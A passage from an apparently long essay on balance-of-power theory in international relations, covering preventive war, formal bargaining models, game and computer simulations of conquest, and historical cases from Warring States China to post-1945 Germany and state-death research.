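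Repeated dealings don't solve the problem when a loss can be final. People who expect to meet again can often cooperate by punishing anyone who cheats. Fearon compares some states to two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. The victim couldn't retaliate, so the prospect of future meetings doesn't deter the first shot. Other states could punish a state that destroyed another, but only while they were still strong enough.

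### Preventive war when states grow at different rates

In *Preventive War and the Balance of Power* (1987), Niou and Ordeshook extended their model to states whose resources grow at different rates. States that foresee losing their independence may fight early, while they still can. A coalition may also strike a state it expects to become predominant, even before that state holds more than half of all resources.

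A state can lose its protection without any rival coming near predominance. Four states with 75 units each are all essential, because it takes three of them to win. Suppose three of them grow by a fifth, to 90 units each, while the fourth, D, stays at 75. Any two of the larger states now have 180 units and can beat the third and D, which have 165 together. D is almost as big as the others, but no coalition needs it any more. If D sees this coming, it has a reason to fight now, while coalitions still need its help.

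Five equal states are safer in this respect because if one falls behind, the other four can still split two against two, and the weaker state then decides which pair wins. This is a modest argument for Kaplan's choice of five states over four, but it holds only while the other four remain equally strong.

In the system of 120, 50, 50, 40 and 40, a coalition has a motive to strike first if everyone expects A to grow by 60 per cent over the next decade while the others stand still. A would then have 192 units against their combined 180, so the four can defeat A today but not in ten years. E could normally save itself by giving A resources, but a gift now would only put A further past half after it grows, so E does better to join B, C and D.

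A can try to prevent the attack by sharing its gains. In the classical balance of power, a state that gained territory was supposed to let its rivals gain something too, a practice called compensation. Fearon sees it as a way for a rising state to weaken its rivals' motive for preventive war. If A hands the others 5 units before it grows, it will reach 184 units and they will have 185. If it keeps growing at the same rate, it must give away about 23 per cent of its resources each decade to stay below half of the total. It would still grow by about 23 per cent a decade after these payments.

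This bargain can work if A pays before each round of growth and the others notice a missed payment in time to act. When growth is sudden or hidden, they may notice only after they can no longer win. A coalition that worries about this may act before A misses a payment.

Preventive war also changes what the attackers want. If A's lead came from seizing a province, they could take the province back and stop. When the lead comes from faster growth, taking resources only delays A. Suppose the four attack at once and take half of A's 120 units. If A keeps growing by 60 per cent a decade and the four still don't grow, A overtakes them in the third decade instead of the first. To be safe for good, they would have to destroy A or whatever makes it grow. Strategists make a similar case for sabotaging a rival's AI programme. The coalition can therefore lose its reason for limited war aims while parity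 still holds, because it expects parity to end.

### Restraint without a coalition to fear

If A becomes predominant, it no longer needs an ally. If it still shows restraint, the reason must be something other than fear of a future coalition against it, such as what it would lose by fighting a war to the end.

*Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon 1996) models two states with no third party to rescue either. Each year, one state proposes a division of the territory, and the other accepts it or fights. A war eliminates the loser for good, and each side's chance of winning depends on how much territory it already holds. A predominant state facing all the others is in a similar position, at least if the others act together.

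Suppose, as before, that war costs 1 unit, next year's benefits count for 0.9 of this year's, and the two states start with half the territory each. If a state's chance of winning equals its share of the territory, the proposer can take one more percentage point of the territory each year. Each loss is too small to be worth a war, and after fifty years the other state is gone. If next year's benefits count for 0.95, this takes two hundred years.

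The outcome changes if territory matters less in war. When each percentage point of territory raises the chance of winning by only half a point, the concessions stop at a division of 70 to 30. The smaller state becomes more determined as it loses ground, because the value it places on its remaining territory rises faster than its military prospects decline. When each point of territory shifts the odds by two points, an even start again ends in the other state's elimination. A proposer that starts with less than 40 per cent has to make the concessions itself, until it has almost nothing left.

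A loser can survive without allies if defence is easy enough. It may also keep something because the winner would lose more by crushing it than it would gain. Fearon cites Paul Kecskemeti's 1958 observation that defeated countries often retain bargaining power even after their armies are destroyed. In Fearon's model, the state making the offer can never be eliminated completely, because it can always keep a piece of territory too small for the other state to fight over.

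The damage war causes can also work against the weak. A state that can only accept or refuse a demand may give up its sovereignty without a fight, since a war it would almost certainly lose would only add to its losses. The prospect of damage also protects weak states less when the stronger side expects to suffer little of it, so an actor with a decisive strategic advantage would have much less reason to stop than a state with just over half the system's power.

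Shared norms might restrain even an actor that could win easily. Kaplan allowed that states might keep a system going for cultural reasons when a cleverer strategy would upset it. They might regard certain moves as unacceptable, or share a mistaken idea of the best strategy that nobody had yet challenged. He also warned that it is hard to tell whether a belief guides a government or merely justifies a decision it made for strategic reasons.

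When states are evenly matched, a government that spares a loser on principle behaves just like one that fears the next coalition. Long periods of restraint among such states are therefore weak evidence that one of them would stay restrained after becoming predominant. Better evidence would come from cases in which a state could easily have destroyed a rival, did not need it as an ally, and still spared it.

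## Simulated and played balance-of-power systems

History offers few clear cases of a state sparing a rival it neither feared nor needed, and researchers can't rerun a past war with one condition changed. They can rerun a game or computer simulation as often as they like, changing only the number of players, for example, or what a winner may take. In *From Agents to Outcomes*, Pepinsky (2005) gives this as one of three reasons for simulating world politics. The other two are that some problems have no known mathematical solution, and that many small interactions can produce results nobody would guess from the rules.

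### People playing states

Kaplan and colleagues invented their 1960 game because theorists often have trouble seeing everything that follows from their own models. They regarded the game as a device for "playing out" models and theories, including Kaplan's own, rather than as a model itself. Kaplan called it a "table-stakes" game, a poker term meaning that players can bet only the money they have on the table. He assumed that human players would ignore the worst strategies from the start and that repeated play would weed out the other poor ones. The remaining strategies should be the equilibrium strategies, which no player would gain by abandoning.

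In 1961 Kaplan described plans for a game that nobody had yet run systematically. An experimenter could vary the number of players, how fast their economies grew and how strong their armies were, and could instruct some players to deceive the others or to stick to a particular style. The experimenter could also change the rewards for risky moves or for trying to dominate. These changes could separate the effect of the number of players from the effect of Kaplan's rules of conduct. For example, the experimenter could keep five players and make domination more rewarding, or keep the rewards the same and remove two players.

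Even if all the players survived, it might not be for the reason the theory gives. Kaplan's example was the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two prisoners does better by confessing, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither confessed. Two prisoners who stay silent because they misunderstand their situation do better than two who understand it and confess, and may conclude that they acted rationally. Players in a balance-of-power game could likewise spare each other by mistake, and more experienced players might not spare each other.

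In *Balance of Power and System Stability*, Van Belle (1998) used the internet to collect a very large number of games in a short time. Seven people played each game, a simulation of power politics with no government above the players. Van Belle recorded how power was distributed among them and how many survived to the end, then compared the results with the predictions of Wagner and of Niou and Ordeshook. The simulation was simpler than real politics but much messier than the formal models.

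Van Belle turned four propositions about power, numbers and stability into five hypotheses. Testing one factor at a time gave some clear statistical results, but analysing several factors together produced what Van Belle called "a modest surprise". The two analyses can disagree in a game like this because the number of players and their shares of power change together. The average share is 14 per cent with seven players and 33 per cent with three, so a test of either factor alone partly measures the other.

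The design also makes it hard to isolate the effect of the number of players. If every game starts with seven players, a five-player system appears only after two have lost everything. The remaining five may be unusually aggressive or skilled, and they have just seen elimination succeed. Five players who had started together might treat each other differently. The effect of the distribution of power is hard to isolate too, because the distributions arose during play. A cautious group might keep its shares even and also spare its weakest member, in which case the even shares would not have caused the restraint.

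A teacher writing for E-International Relations describes a classroom game in which all the states but one often join forces immediately and destroy the one left out. They do this even though no state has threatened another and the teams know nothing about each other. When the teacher asks why, most of the attackers say that somebody would have attacked them if they had not moved first.

Greed alone doesn't explain such a large coalition. Suppose five states have 60 units each and the winners split whatever the losers had. Three states that destroy two gain 40 units each, but four that destroy one gain only 15 each. Joining the larger group makes more sense for students who mainly want to avoid being the victim. This evidence is a teacher's anecdote without a count of games, and students risk far less in a classroom game than states do in a war. Still, it shows how fear can lead people into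 a war of elimination when no player is close to predominance.

### Wars in a computer program

To simulate wars on a computer, a researcher must choose an environment, the actors in it and the rules they follow. In Pepinsky's example, the environment is a flat map divided into squares, and each square is a state. A state compares resources to choose which neighbour to attack, and each side has an even chance of winning. The winner takes the loser's territory, and the enlarged state follows the same rules in the next round. The researcher runs the program many times to see whether the same pattern always appears, then changes a rule and runs it again.

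Political scientists have used programs to study conquest since at least 1977, when Bremer and Mihalka published one that Pepinsky's review mentions. In *Exploring Realpolitik* (1990), Cusack and Stoll argued that people disagree about power politics largely because its main concepts are vague, and that a simulation can help because it has to embody those concepts. They used their own program to test which strategies help or harm a state in a multistate system. Kaplan left open what counts as a limited objective, but a programmer has to define it because the program has to calculate how much territory changes hands after each war.

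In Pepinsky's example, the loser of each war disappears, so a system of n states has one survivor after n − 1 wars. Five states are reduced to one after four wars, and a hundred after ninety-nine. Starting with more states delays this outcome but doesn't prevent it.

Now suppose that the winner takes only one province. The system still ends with a single survivor if the wars go on for ever, because sooner or later every state but one has a long enough run of bad luck. But it takes much longer. If the states start with a₁, a₂ and so on provinces, and R is the total, the average number of wars before one state owns everything is

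(R² − a₁² − a₂² − …) / 2.

The formula works because each even fight over one province raises the sum of the squared holdings by 2 on average, and that sum reaches R² when one state holds everything. It doesn't matter which states fight. The table applies the formula to a map of 60 provinces, divided equally at the start.

| Winner takes | 3 states | 5 states | 10 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| The loser's whole territory | 2 wars | 4 wars | 9 wars |
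| Two provinces | 300 wars | 360 wars | 405 wars |
| One province | 1,200 wars | 1,440 wars | 1,620 wars |

In this model, limiting what winners take does far more than adding states to delay the point at which only one state survives. If winners take one province at a time, going from three states to ten makes the system last only about a third longer. Limiting winners to one province instead of two makes the system last four times as long, and limiting them to two provinces instead of total conquest has a much larger effect than either of those changes.

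However, Kaplan's definition of stability requires every major state to survive, and by that measure more states can make a system less stable, because each has less territory to lose before it disappears. If the winner of each war takes one province and every pair of states is equally likely to fight, two states with 30 provinces each last 900 wars on average before one disappears. With three states of 20 provinces each, the first disappears after an average of 400 wars. With sixty states of one province each, the first war destroys one.

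### Letting losers recover

Readmission is harder to program than limited spoils, because the programmer must decide what the defeated state gets back. If a rule restores every state that loses its last province, no state disappears, but only because the programmer has ruled it out. A more informative rule would restore such states only some of the time.

Suppose two states start with ten provinces each and are equally likely to win each war, and the winner takes one province from the loser. On average, one state loses everything after 100 wars. If the winner lets a state that has lost everything return nine times out of ten, the average time before a permanent elimination depends on how many provinces the returning state gets. With one province, the average rises to only 271 wars, because a state that small is soon in danger again. With five, it rises to 775, and with all ten, to 1,000.

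So a treaty that readmits a defeated power but leaves it almost nothing adds little to its chances of survival under these rules. Kaplan wanted defeated states back as acceptable partners, and a partner has to be strong enough to be useful. This example has only two states, so the small returning state can't look for allies, who might protect it better than provinces do.

### Whether outsiders help the weaker side

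Even odds are easy to program, but they are a strange assumption for a balance of power because they give a state with one province the same chance of winning as a state with nineteen. If each side's chance of winning equals its share of the territory, the two states with ten provinces each last only about 21 wars on average, compared with 100 under even odds. This is because an early winner becomes more likely to win again, so its lead tends to grow.

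Neighbours can reverse the larger state's advantage by helping the smaller one. Suppose they take no territory for themselves, and that whenever they intervene they reverse the odds, so that a state with 8 provinces beats one with 12 in 60 per cent of wars instead of 40. How long the two-state rivalry lasts on average then depends on how reliably the neighbours intervene.

| Share of wars in which neighbours help the smaller side | Average number of wars before one state disappears |
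|---|---|
| None | 21 |
| Half | 100 |
| Nine in ten | 26,000 |
| All | 556,000 |

Help in half the wars only restores even odds. Help in every war makes the rivalry last about 26,000 times as long as it would without any, because the odds turn against a state each time it pulls ahead. If help is missing in one war in ten, most of this protection is lost, but the rivalry still lasts far longer than it would with no help. By comparison, the change from three states to ten made a difference of about a third.

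These figures support Kaplan's rule against predominance more than his claim about the number of actors, but the example assumes much of what his critics dispute. The neighbours never ask for anything in return or join the attacker, and they remain strong enough to change the likely outcome even when one rival holds nineteen of the twenty provinces. Powell found no general tendency for states to balance in this way. A real system also needs at least a third state that can help, and probably more if some stay neutral, but additional states help only if they intervene against the attacker.

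A programmer can also produce the opposite result without changing the number of states or the spoils. If the stronger side always wins and a state attacks only a neighbour half its size or smaller, five equal states never fight. If one of them doubles in strength and the others each stand alone, it can conquer them one after another. If the other four defend each other, they are twice as strong as the attacker and can stop it. The system would therefore look much less safe in a program without alliances than in one with dependable alliances.

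For this reason Pepinsky asked how well the findings of international simulations hold up when researchers specify the system differently. He argued that simulation researchers had paid too little attention to the long debate about what the international system is made of and how states behave in it. Researchers who model states as identical squares have already taken a position in that debate. He thought they should keep using simulation but examine these choices more carefully.

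In Pepinsky's comparison, an engineer who simulates the lift on a wing can take the behaviour of air from physics. Nobody has equally reliable laws for how governments choose allies or treat defeated enemies. Running a program a million times shows precisely what follows from its rules, but it cannot show whether real neighbours help the weaker side in half of all wars or nearly all of them. People who play a game make their own choices, so their behaviour is better evidence about human conduct than a program's output. However, the organiser still chooses the prizes, and a player who can start another game tomorrow has less reason for caution than a government that could lose its country.

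## Historical state systems and the fate of defeated powers

The historical record covers more than two thousand years of governments that really could lose their countries, including victors who had to decide what to do with a beaten rival. The table gives a rough judgment of whether the three assumptions held in each of six episodes.

| Episode | Major states | Rough parity | Limited war aims | Readmission |
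|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warring States China, 356–221 BC | 7 | Until about 257 BC | No | No |
| Seven Years' War, 1756–63 | 5 | Yes | No, but the attempt failed | Yes, quickly |
| Partitions of Poland, 1772–95 | 5, without Poland | Yes | Only among the partitioning powers | Not until 1918 |
| Settlement with France, 1814–18 | 5 | Yes, after Napoleon's defeat | Yes | Yes |
| Settlement with Germany, 1919 | 7 | Yes | Mostly | Late and partial |
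| Settlement with Germany, 1945 | 2 superpowers | Probably | No | Yes, as two states in rival camps |

### Qin and its six rivals

For about three centuries, the states of ancient China behaved much as balance-of-power theory predicts. Chu, a large southern state, pushed north until an alliance led by Qi stopped it in 656 BC. Jin checked Chu again in 632, and neither could subdue the other. Wu captured Chu's capital in 506 but overreached, and neighbouring Yue conquered Wu in 473. Wei and then Qi tried to dominate the system in the fourth and third centuries, but their rivals defeated both. Hui, in *Toward a Dynamic Theory of International Politics* (2004), compares this system with Europe between 1495 and 1815 and asks why only the Chinese one ended in conquest by a single state.

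Qin, the eventual conqueror, was one of the weaker of the seven major states in the early fourth century BC (the others were Chu, Qi, Zhao, Wei, Han and Yan), and had recently lost a strategic border region to Wei. From 356 BC, Qin's rulers replaced nobles with appointed officials, down to the village level. They gave land to every registered man, taxed almost everything he produced above subsistence, and conscripted him. Other states had tried most of these measures, but Qin applied them more thoroughly. Before the reforms, Qin started 11 of the 161 wars that involved a great power. Afterwards it started 51 of 95, and won 47 of those it started.

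Under Kaplan's rule against predominance, the other six states should have combined against Qin. By Hui's count, they formed alliances in response to only eight of Qin's 51 wars. Qin defeated or dissolved five of these alliances, and the other three beat Qin without stopping its rise. The six also kept fighting each other, in 27 of the 95 wars. Zhao built an excellent cavalry and used it to conquer a smaller neighbour. In 279 BC it agreed to a truce with Qin, which wanted to be free to invade Chu.

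Some of this was short-sighted greed, but the six also struggled to tell which state to fear. Qi was stronger than Qin until about 288 BC. Qin exploited this by turning the others' balancing efforts against Qi, and in 284 a coalition devastated Qi. By balancing as the theory recommends, the allies crippled the power best placed to resist Qin.

Qin abandoned limited war aims decades before the rough equality of power among the states ended. It adopted a policy of "attacking not only territory but also people", killing so many enemy soldiers that a defeated state could not rebuild its army. It annihilated the elite troops of Han and Wei in 293 BC, took the western half of Chu in 279, and crushed Zhao in 260. By 257 it held about half the territory in the system, and Hui judges that the other six states together were no longer a match for it. Qin annexed the six one by one between 230 and 221.

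Qin could still be defeated after it passed the halfway mark. In 247 BC an alliance commanded by a general from Wei defeated Qin's army and drove it back to the Yellow River. The allies had been wasting part of their strength by fighting as separate armies, and under a single commander they could still win against half the system. Qin then bribed officials at the Wei court to spread a rumour that the general wanted the throne. The king dismissed him, and the alliance fell apart. Hui thinks unification became more or less inevitable only after that.

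Hui's comparison also raises the question of why European rulers were restrained. They did not massacre defeated armies, and their wars often ended close to where they had begun. One explanation, Kaplan's, is that they relied heavily on allies, and Hui suggests that they could not slaughter the soldiers of a state whose help they might need. Another is that they were too poor and disorganised to do more. The French and Habsburg governments, both constantly close to bankruptcy, borrowed against future taxes, sold public offices, and hired mercenaries who mutinied when unpaid. Hui calls the result a balance of relative weaknesses.

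If poverty kept wars limited, restraint should have declined once European states learned to tax and conscript effectively. Hui points out that Prussia, Russia and to some extent Austria had made such reforms by the time they partitioned Poland, and that revolutionary France went further than any of them before Napoleon overran much of the continent. That sequence favours the second explanation, poverty, although the settlement after Napoleon's defeat fits the first one better.

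### The plan to reduce Prussia

In 1756 Europe had Kaplan's minimum of five major powers: Britain, France, Austria, Russia and Prussia. Within a year, France, Austria and Russia were fighting to end Prussia's status as a major power.

Prussia seized the rich province of Silesia from Austria in 1740. Kaunitz, who directed Austrian foreign policy, wanted to recover it and strip Prussia of enough other territory to make it a minor German state again. A treaty between France and Austria in May 1757 promised pieces of Prussia to Austria, Sweden, Saxony and others, while Russia meant to take East Prussia. Frederick II, the Prussian king, would have kept a throne and his core province of Brandenburg, so on a narrow reading of Kaplan's third rule, nobody was trying to eliminate Prussia. But the rule protects essential actors in Kaplan's sense, and Kaunitz's plan would have ended Prussia's status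 as one.

Rough parity held throughout, since none of Austria, France or Russia could have defeated the other four powers together. This did little to protect Prussia, which had between four and five million people and faced a coalition with many times as many. Britain paid Frederick a large subsidy and kept the French busy, but it had few soldiers to spare for Germany. After Russian and Austrian troops routed Frederick's army at Kunersdorf in August 1759, he wrote that he believed everything was lost.

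Prussia survived because the coalition broke up, but Frederick did not split it by making one member a better offer, as a threatened state does in Niou and Ordeshook's model. He had little to offer Russia that its army did not already occupy. The Russian empress Elizabeth died in January 1762, and her successor, Peter III, admired Frederick, handed back East Prussia and proposed an alliance. Peter wanted Prussian help in a quarrel with Denmark, so there was a bargain of sorts, but few other Russian rulers would have accepted it. His wife Catherine overthrew him within months and cancelled the alliance, but she did not resume the war. The peace of 1763 left Prussia with Silesia.

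A defender of Kaplan could reply that Catherine had good reason to stop, because destroying Prussia would have left Austria without a rival in Germany. French ministers had similar doubts and reduced their commitments to Austria from 1759. These calculations probably helped keep the peace once it came. But three great powers had spent years trying to do what Kaplan's rule forbids, and Empress Elizabeth's death did more to save Prussia than their doubts did.

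Prussia's former enemies readily readmitted it as a partner. Russia made a formal alliance with Prussia in 1764, and in 1772 Austria, which had fought to dismember Prussia, joined both of them in partitioning Poland.

### Poland and the meaning of "essential"

The first partition of Poland began as a way to avoid a war between great powers. Russia was defeating the Ottoman Empire so badly that Austria might have fought to keep Russia away from the Danube. Frederick II of Prussia proposed that Russia take land from Poland instead, and that Austria and Prussia take matching pieces. In 1772 Poland lost nearly a third of its territory. Russia and Prussia took more in 1793, and in 1795 the three powers divided what remained. Two years later they secretly agreed never to use the name of the Kingdom of Poland again, in effect refusing to readmit it to the state system.

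The partitioning powers kept their balance with one another throughout. Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth (2007) note in *The Balance of Power in World History* that compensation lets great powers do this. Suppose three powers hold 60 units each and their neighbour holds 30. If each takes 10, all three hold 70, and none has moved closer to predominance over the other two. Rough parity and the practice of compensation both survive the neighbour's elimination.

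Poland's position made it more vulnerable. Fazal (2004), in *State Death in the International System*, found that buffer states, which lie between two rivals, are significantly more likely to die than other states. Each rival fears that the other will seize the buffer and gain strength from it, and because of the commitment problem, neither can credibly promise to leave it alone. Partition solves this for the rivals because each takes a share and neither gets the whole.

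The usual defence of Kaplan's rule is that Poland was no longer an essential actor. This is a good defence for the partition of 1772, because the evidence for it predates the partition. Any single deputy could break up the Polish parliament and void its decisions. Poland's army had fewer than 20,000 men, while Prussia's had more than 150,000. Russian troops had ensured the election of Poland's king in 1764. Jack Levy's widely used list of great powers since 1495 does not include Poland.

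Poland probably wasn't essential in the game-theoretic sense either. If each of the five great powers had 58 units and Poland had 10, any three powers would win and any two would lose, whether or not Poland joined them. No coalition needed its help, so by the 1986 theorem it had nothing to bargain with.

The defence is much weaker for the later partitions. In 1790 Prussia signed a defensive alliance with Poland, so at least one great power regarded Poland as a possible partner. The Polish parliament had voted to expand the army to 100,000 men, and in May 1791 it adopted a constitution that abolished the single deputy's veto. Russia invaded a year later, and Prussia abandoned its ally and took a share of the land. Kaplan's sixth rule lets the powers promote a minor state to fill a vacancy, but here they destroyed one that was trying to promote itself. A rule that protects only the current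 great powers does not preserve the states that could later join them.

The same powers were also supposed to be containing revolutionary France. Prussia and Austria remained preoccupied with Poland while they fought in the west, and Prussia left the war in 1795. Compensation among three neighbours therefore weakened the wider coalition just as France was emerging as a candidate for predominance. According to *The Balance of Power in International Relations* (Little, 2007), Americans debating independence also worried that the European powers might partition their new state as they had Poland.

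The Polish case does not have to make the rule impossible to break, as Boulding feared it would, but the Chinese case shows how easily that can happen. In Hui's account, Han and Wei lost their great-power status in 293 BC and Qi in 284 BC, long before Qin annexed any of them. A determined defender of the rule could say that Qin never eliminated an essential actor, because it first reduced each one to a minor state.

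To block this move and make the rule falsifiable, one has to list the essential actors in advance and treat forcible demotion as elimination. A list made in China in 356 BC would have seven states. Qin eliminated the other six within 135 years, so the rule failed there. A list made in Europe in 1763 would have five, and all five were still great powers in 1914, if Germany counts as Prussia's successor. The rule held in Europe, but only narrowly, since Napoleon took about half of Prussia's territory in 1807. Poland would not have been on the 1763 list, so its first partition is not evidence for or against the rule.

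### France after Napoleon

Napoleon's France came closer than any other European state of its time to following Qin's path. It had universal conscription, a national tax system and officers promoted on merit. Hui thinks it nearly succeeded and gives several reasons for its failure. French innovations were revolutionary and frightened every neighbour, whereas Qin's reforms improved on its rivals' existing practices and so alarmed nobody for decades. The states Napoleon conquered also had weak administrations, which made them hard to absorb. A coalition including Britain, Russia, Austria and Prussia defeated him in 1813 and 1814.

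The treaty of May 1814 left France with its frontiers of 1792, slightly larger than before the Revolution, and demanded no indemnity. The victors could have partitioned France, as three of them had partitioned Poland. But they had helped to replace Napoleon with a king from the old royal family, which let them blame Napoleon for the wars and still negotiate with France.

At the Congress of Vienna, Russia claimed most of Poland and Prussia claimed all of Saxony. In January 1815, nine months after Napoleon's abdication, Austria and Britain signed a secret alliance with France against them. The four victors had split two against two, so France, which they had just defeated, could decide which pair was stronger. This episode fits Kaplan's argument for sparing a loser better than any other.

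After Napoleon returned in March 1815, the allies imposed harsher terms. The second peace, in November, reduced France to its frontiers of 1790, imposed an indemnity of 700 million francs and stationed 150,000 foreign troops in France. Some Prussian leaders also wanted Alsace and Lorraine, but Britain and Russia refused. In 1818, once the payments were arranged, the troops left two years early and France joined the regular consultations of the great powers. The other four also secretly renewed their alliance in case France attacked again.

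According to the European history encyclopedia EHNE, France was again able to dominate international relations in Europe by the 1850s. It fought Russia in the Crimean War alongside Britain, its enemy forty years earlier. Readmitting France therefore gave other powers a capable partner, but also a potential threat.

All three assumptions held in this settlement, but besides needing future allies, the victors had a reason to be generous that had little to do with the balance of power. They feared revolution at home, and a humiliated French king might have been overthrown in another French revolution.

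### Germany after two defeats

The 1919 Treaty of Versailles took about 13 per cent of Germany's European territory, a tenth of its people and all its colonies. It limited the German army to 100,000 men and banned tanks and an air force, and in 1921 the victors set reparations at 132 billion gold marks. Yet Germany kept its unity and most of its industry, and remained potentially the strongest state in Europe west of Russia. In Kaplan's terms, the victors had fought for limited aims, because they had not eliminated an essential actor.

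The victors of the First World War were much slower to let Germany back in. Germany had no real part in negotiating the peace and did not join the League of Nations until 1926. Little recounts that President Woodrow Wilson wanted the League's collective security to replace the balance of power, which he called "the great game, now for ever discredited". But the United States never joined, and the Soviet Union stayed outside until 1934. Germany and the Soviet Union, the two outcasts, signed a treaty at Rapallo in 1922 and began secret military cooperation.

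If Britain, France, Italy, Japan, the United States, Germany and the Soviet Union had been equally strong, they could have formed 35 winning coalitions of four. With the United States, Germany and the Soviet Union unavailable, the only one left was Britain, France, Italy and Japan, and both Italy and Japan later allied themselves with Germany. The powers were far from equal, but America's greater economic strength made its absence matter more than the count suggests.

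Exclusion alone does not explain the Second World War, because Hitler took power after Germany had gained a permanent seat on the League's council in 1926 and its creditors had all but cancelled reparations by 1932. When he rearmed and then sent troops into the Rhineland in 1936, Britain and France had a treaty right to resist but chose not to use it. The settlement had left Germany resentful and capable of recovery, without a reliable coalition to restrain it. Parity survived, since Germany could not beat all the other powers together, but Germany had overrun most of Europe by the time enough of them combined.

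After 1945 the victors reversed both choices. They demanded unconditional surrender, took supreme authority in Germany and divided it into four occupation zones. Germany lost about a quarter of its pre-war territory, and the rest became two states in 1949. The victors had in effect eliminated a major power.

Readmission then came faster than it had after the First World War. West Germany helped found the European Coal and Steel Community in 1951 and joined NATO in 1955, ten years after the surrender. East Germany joined the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact the same year. Each camp wanted German soldiers and industry to use against the other. This is Kaplan's motive for readmission, and it operated with only two dominant powers, although his system requires at least five.

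However, the two German states that the camps readmitted were not the kind of ally Kaplan had in mind. Neither was free to change sides, so neither could act as the swing partner that France had been in 1815. Foreign troops also stayed in both, which made them much safer to rearm. Comparing the two settlements suggests that readmission matters more for later peace than restraint in taking territory. The comparison can't prove this, because after 1945 Germany was also divided, occupied and caught between two superpowers.

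### Systems beyond Europe

Most balance-of-power theorists worked from the European record. In *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History*, Wohlforth, Little and colleagues (2007) used eight case studies from outside modern Europe, covering more than two thousand years, to test Waltz's claim that hegemony leads to balance "through all of the centuries we can contemplate". Since the claim is universal, they argued, one important counterexample is enough to refute it.

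The book-length version by Kaufman and colleagues has chapters on Assyria, Persia and the Greek city-states, the Mediterranean crisis that opened the way for Rome, Rome's constitution and expansion, ancient India, Warring States China, the Americas from 1400 to 1800, and East Asia from 1300 to 1900. They report that the outcome "over and over again" was hegemony. They also checked whether states had tried to balance, in case balance-of-power theory was right about behaviour and wrong only about results.

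Their explanations of failure resemble Hui's account of Qin. Resisting a rising power benefits every threatened state, so each is tempted to leave the resistance to the others. Distant states feel less urgency, and neighbours may prefer a mild form of submission to a war they expect to lose. Several states may look dangerous at once, so weakening one makes it easier for another to dominate. A rising power can worsen these problems by buying off its opponents one at a time.

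Wohlforth and colleagues found that hegemony is more likely when the leading state can govern the places it conquers well enough to draw strength from them, and when no new great power enters from outside. In Europe, conquerors repeatedly struggled to absorb what they took, and Russia and later the United States came in from the edges to oppose them. The present system covers the whole planet, so no outside power remains to enter it.

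These findings are strong evidence against any assumption that rough parity maintains itself. They bear less directly on Kaplan's kind of stability, because a state can fall under hegemony, as these studies use the term, and still exist centuries later. Kaufman and colleagues define hegemony as one state's effective control over another's foreign policy, and they classify a system as hierarchical if a single state dominates most of it.

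Ming China (1368–1644) comes closer than any of the European cases to a predominant state sparing neighbours it did not need. It was far stronger than Korea or Vietnam and claimed authority over both, but both outlived the dynasty. China did annex Vietnam in 1407, but gave it up twenty years later after a costly revolt. The restored Vietnamese kingdom then resumed diplomatic relations with China, and the Ming never tried to conquer Korea. Resistance, distance and the expense of occupation explain part of this restraint, and shared ideas about rank may explain some of the rest.

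In *The Balance of Power in the Balance*, Nexon (2009) reviewed four books on the subject and concluded that together they provide strong evidence against balance as the normal condition of international politics. Nexon thought a weak version of the theory might be saved. A claim that states sometimes balance, and sometimes succeed, would fit both Europe and China but would not support confident predictions about any particular system.

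None of this work was designed to test whether five powers are safer than three. *Two's Company, Three's a Crowd* examines three systems of three powers: the successor kingdoms of Alexander's empire in the third century BC, China's Three Kingdoms in the third century AD, and the rival Chinese dynasties of the sixth century. It argues that when one power suddenly declined, the other two had a strong incentive to race each other to prey on it.

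As Northern Qi weakened, the southern state of Chen seized territory from it in 573, and Northern Zhou conquered the rest in 577, leaving two powers. In 589 the Sui dynasty, which had replaced Northern Zhou, conquered Chen. Under the 1986 theorem, three states in rough parity are all essential and should all survive. But the theorem compares fixed shares, and Northern Qi's share was collapsing. It could offer neither neighbour anything worth more than seizing its territory before the other did.

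### How often states die

Kaplan's rule covers only major states, but a count of all states shows how the risk of conquest has changed. According to *State Death* (2007), nearly half the states on the map in 1816, when Fazal's data begin, no longer exist. Knowt's *State Death in the International System*, a set of exam notes on Fazal's earlier article, gives a total of 50 deaths among 202 states between 1816 and 2003, or about a quarter, and most of these deaths were violent. The notes define state death as the formal loss of control over foreign policy to another state.

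The two proportions differ because they have different denominators. The larger one covers only states that already existed in 1816, many of them small German and Italian states that later became part of unified Germany or Italy. The smaller one also includes every state founded since. Many of those date from decolonisation after 1945, so they have had less time to die and have existed only in a safer period.

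Fazal found that violent state death "virtually ceases after 1945". The exceptions include North Vietnam's conquest of South Vietnam in 1975 and Iraq's annexation of Kuwait in 1990, although a coalition led by the United States restored Kuwait within months. States also continued to conquer parts of other states, as in northern Cyprus in 1974 and Crimea in 2014. Since 1945, war aims have been limited in roughly Kaplan's sense far more often than before, for small states as well as large ones.

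Fazal attributes the change largely to a norm against conquest backed by the United States. Unlike in Kaplan's mechanism, the strongest state forbids conquest and sometimes punishes it. Fazal therefore warned that violent state death could become common again if American power or preferences shifted. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 tested the norm more severely than anything since Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, because Russian troops tried to take the capital and install a new government. They failed mainly because Ukraine fought back with Western weapons, so its survival does not show that the norm restrained Russia.

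Later research raises doubts about how the sovereignty norm works. *How States Die* (Lemke 2025) redefines what counts as a state and finds that victory in conflict isn't associated with longer survival. Its data begin in 1810 and include "territorial contenders", which hold territory but may lack recognition from other states. A review from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) reports that defeat raises the risk of death. It also reports that the norm since 1945 seems to have lowered the death rate of contenders more than that of recognised states, although one would expect it to protect recognised states best. The review finds the results closer to the idea of an international society with shared rules than to realism, which explains state behaviour mainly by power.

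Fazal also found only a tenuous link between a state's power and its survival. Weak states in peaceful areas often survived, while stronger ones located between two rivals might not. Shares of power are therefore a poor guide to which state will die, even if they can indicate whether a coalition could stop the leader.

Great powers have survived better than states in general. Of the five that dominated Europe in 1815, only Austria has broken up. Its nationalities left in 1918 as it lost the First World War. Prussia became the core of a united Germany, which the victors of 1945 divided and which reunited in 1990. Britain, France and Russia still exist, though Russia is much smaller than the Soviet Union was before it collapsed. But this record comes from a single group of states with long ties to one another.

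### Why the record is hard to read

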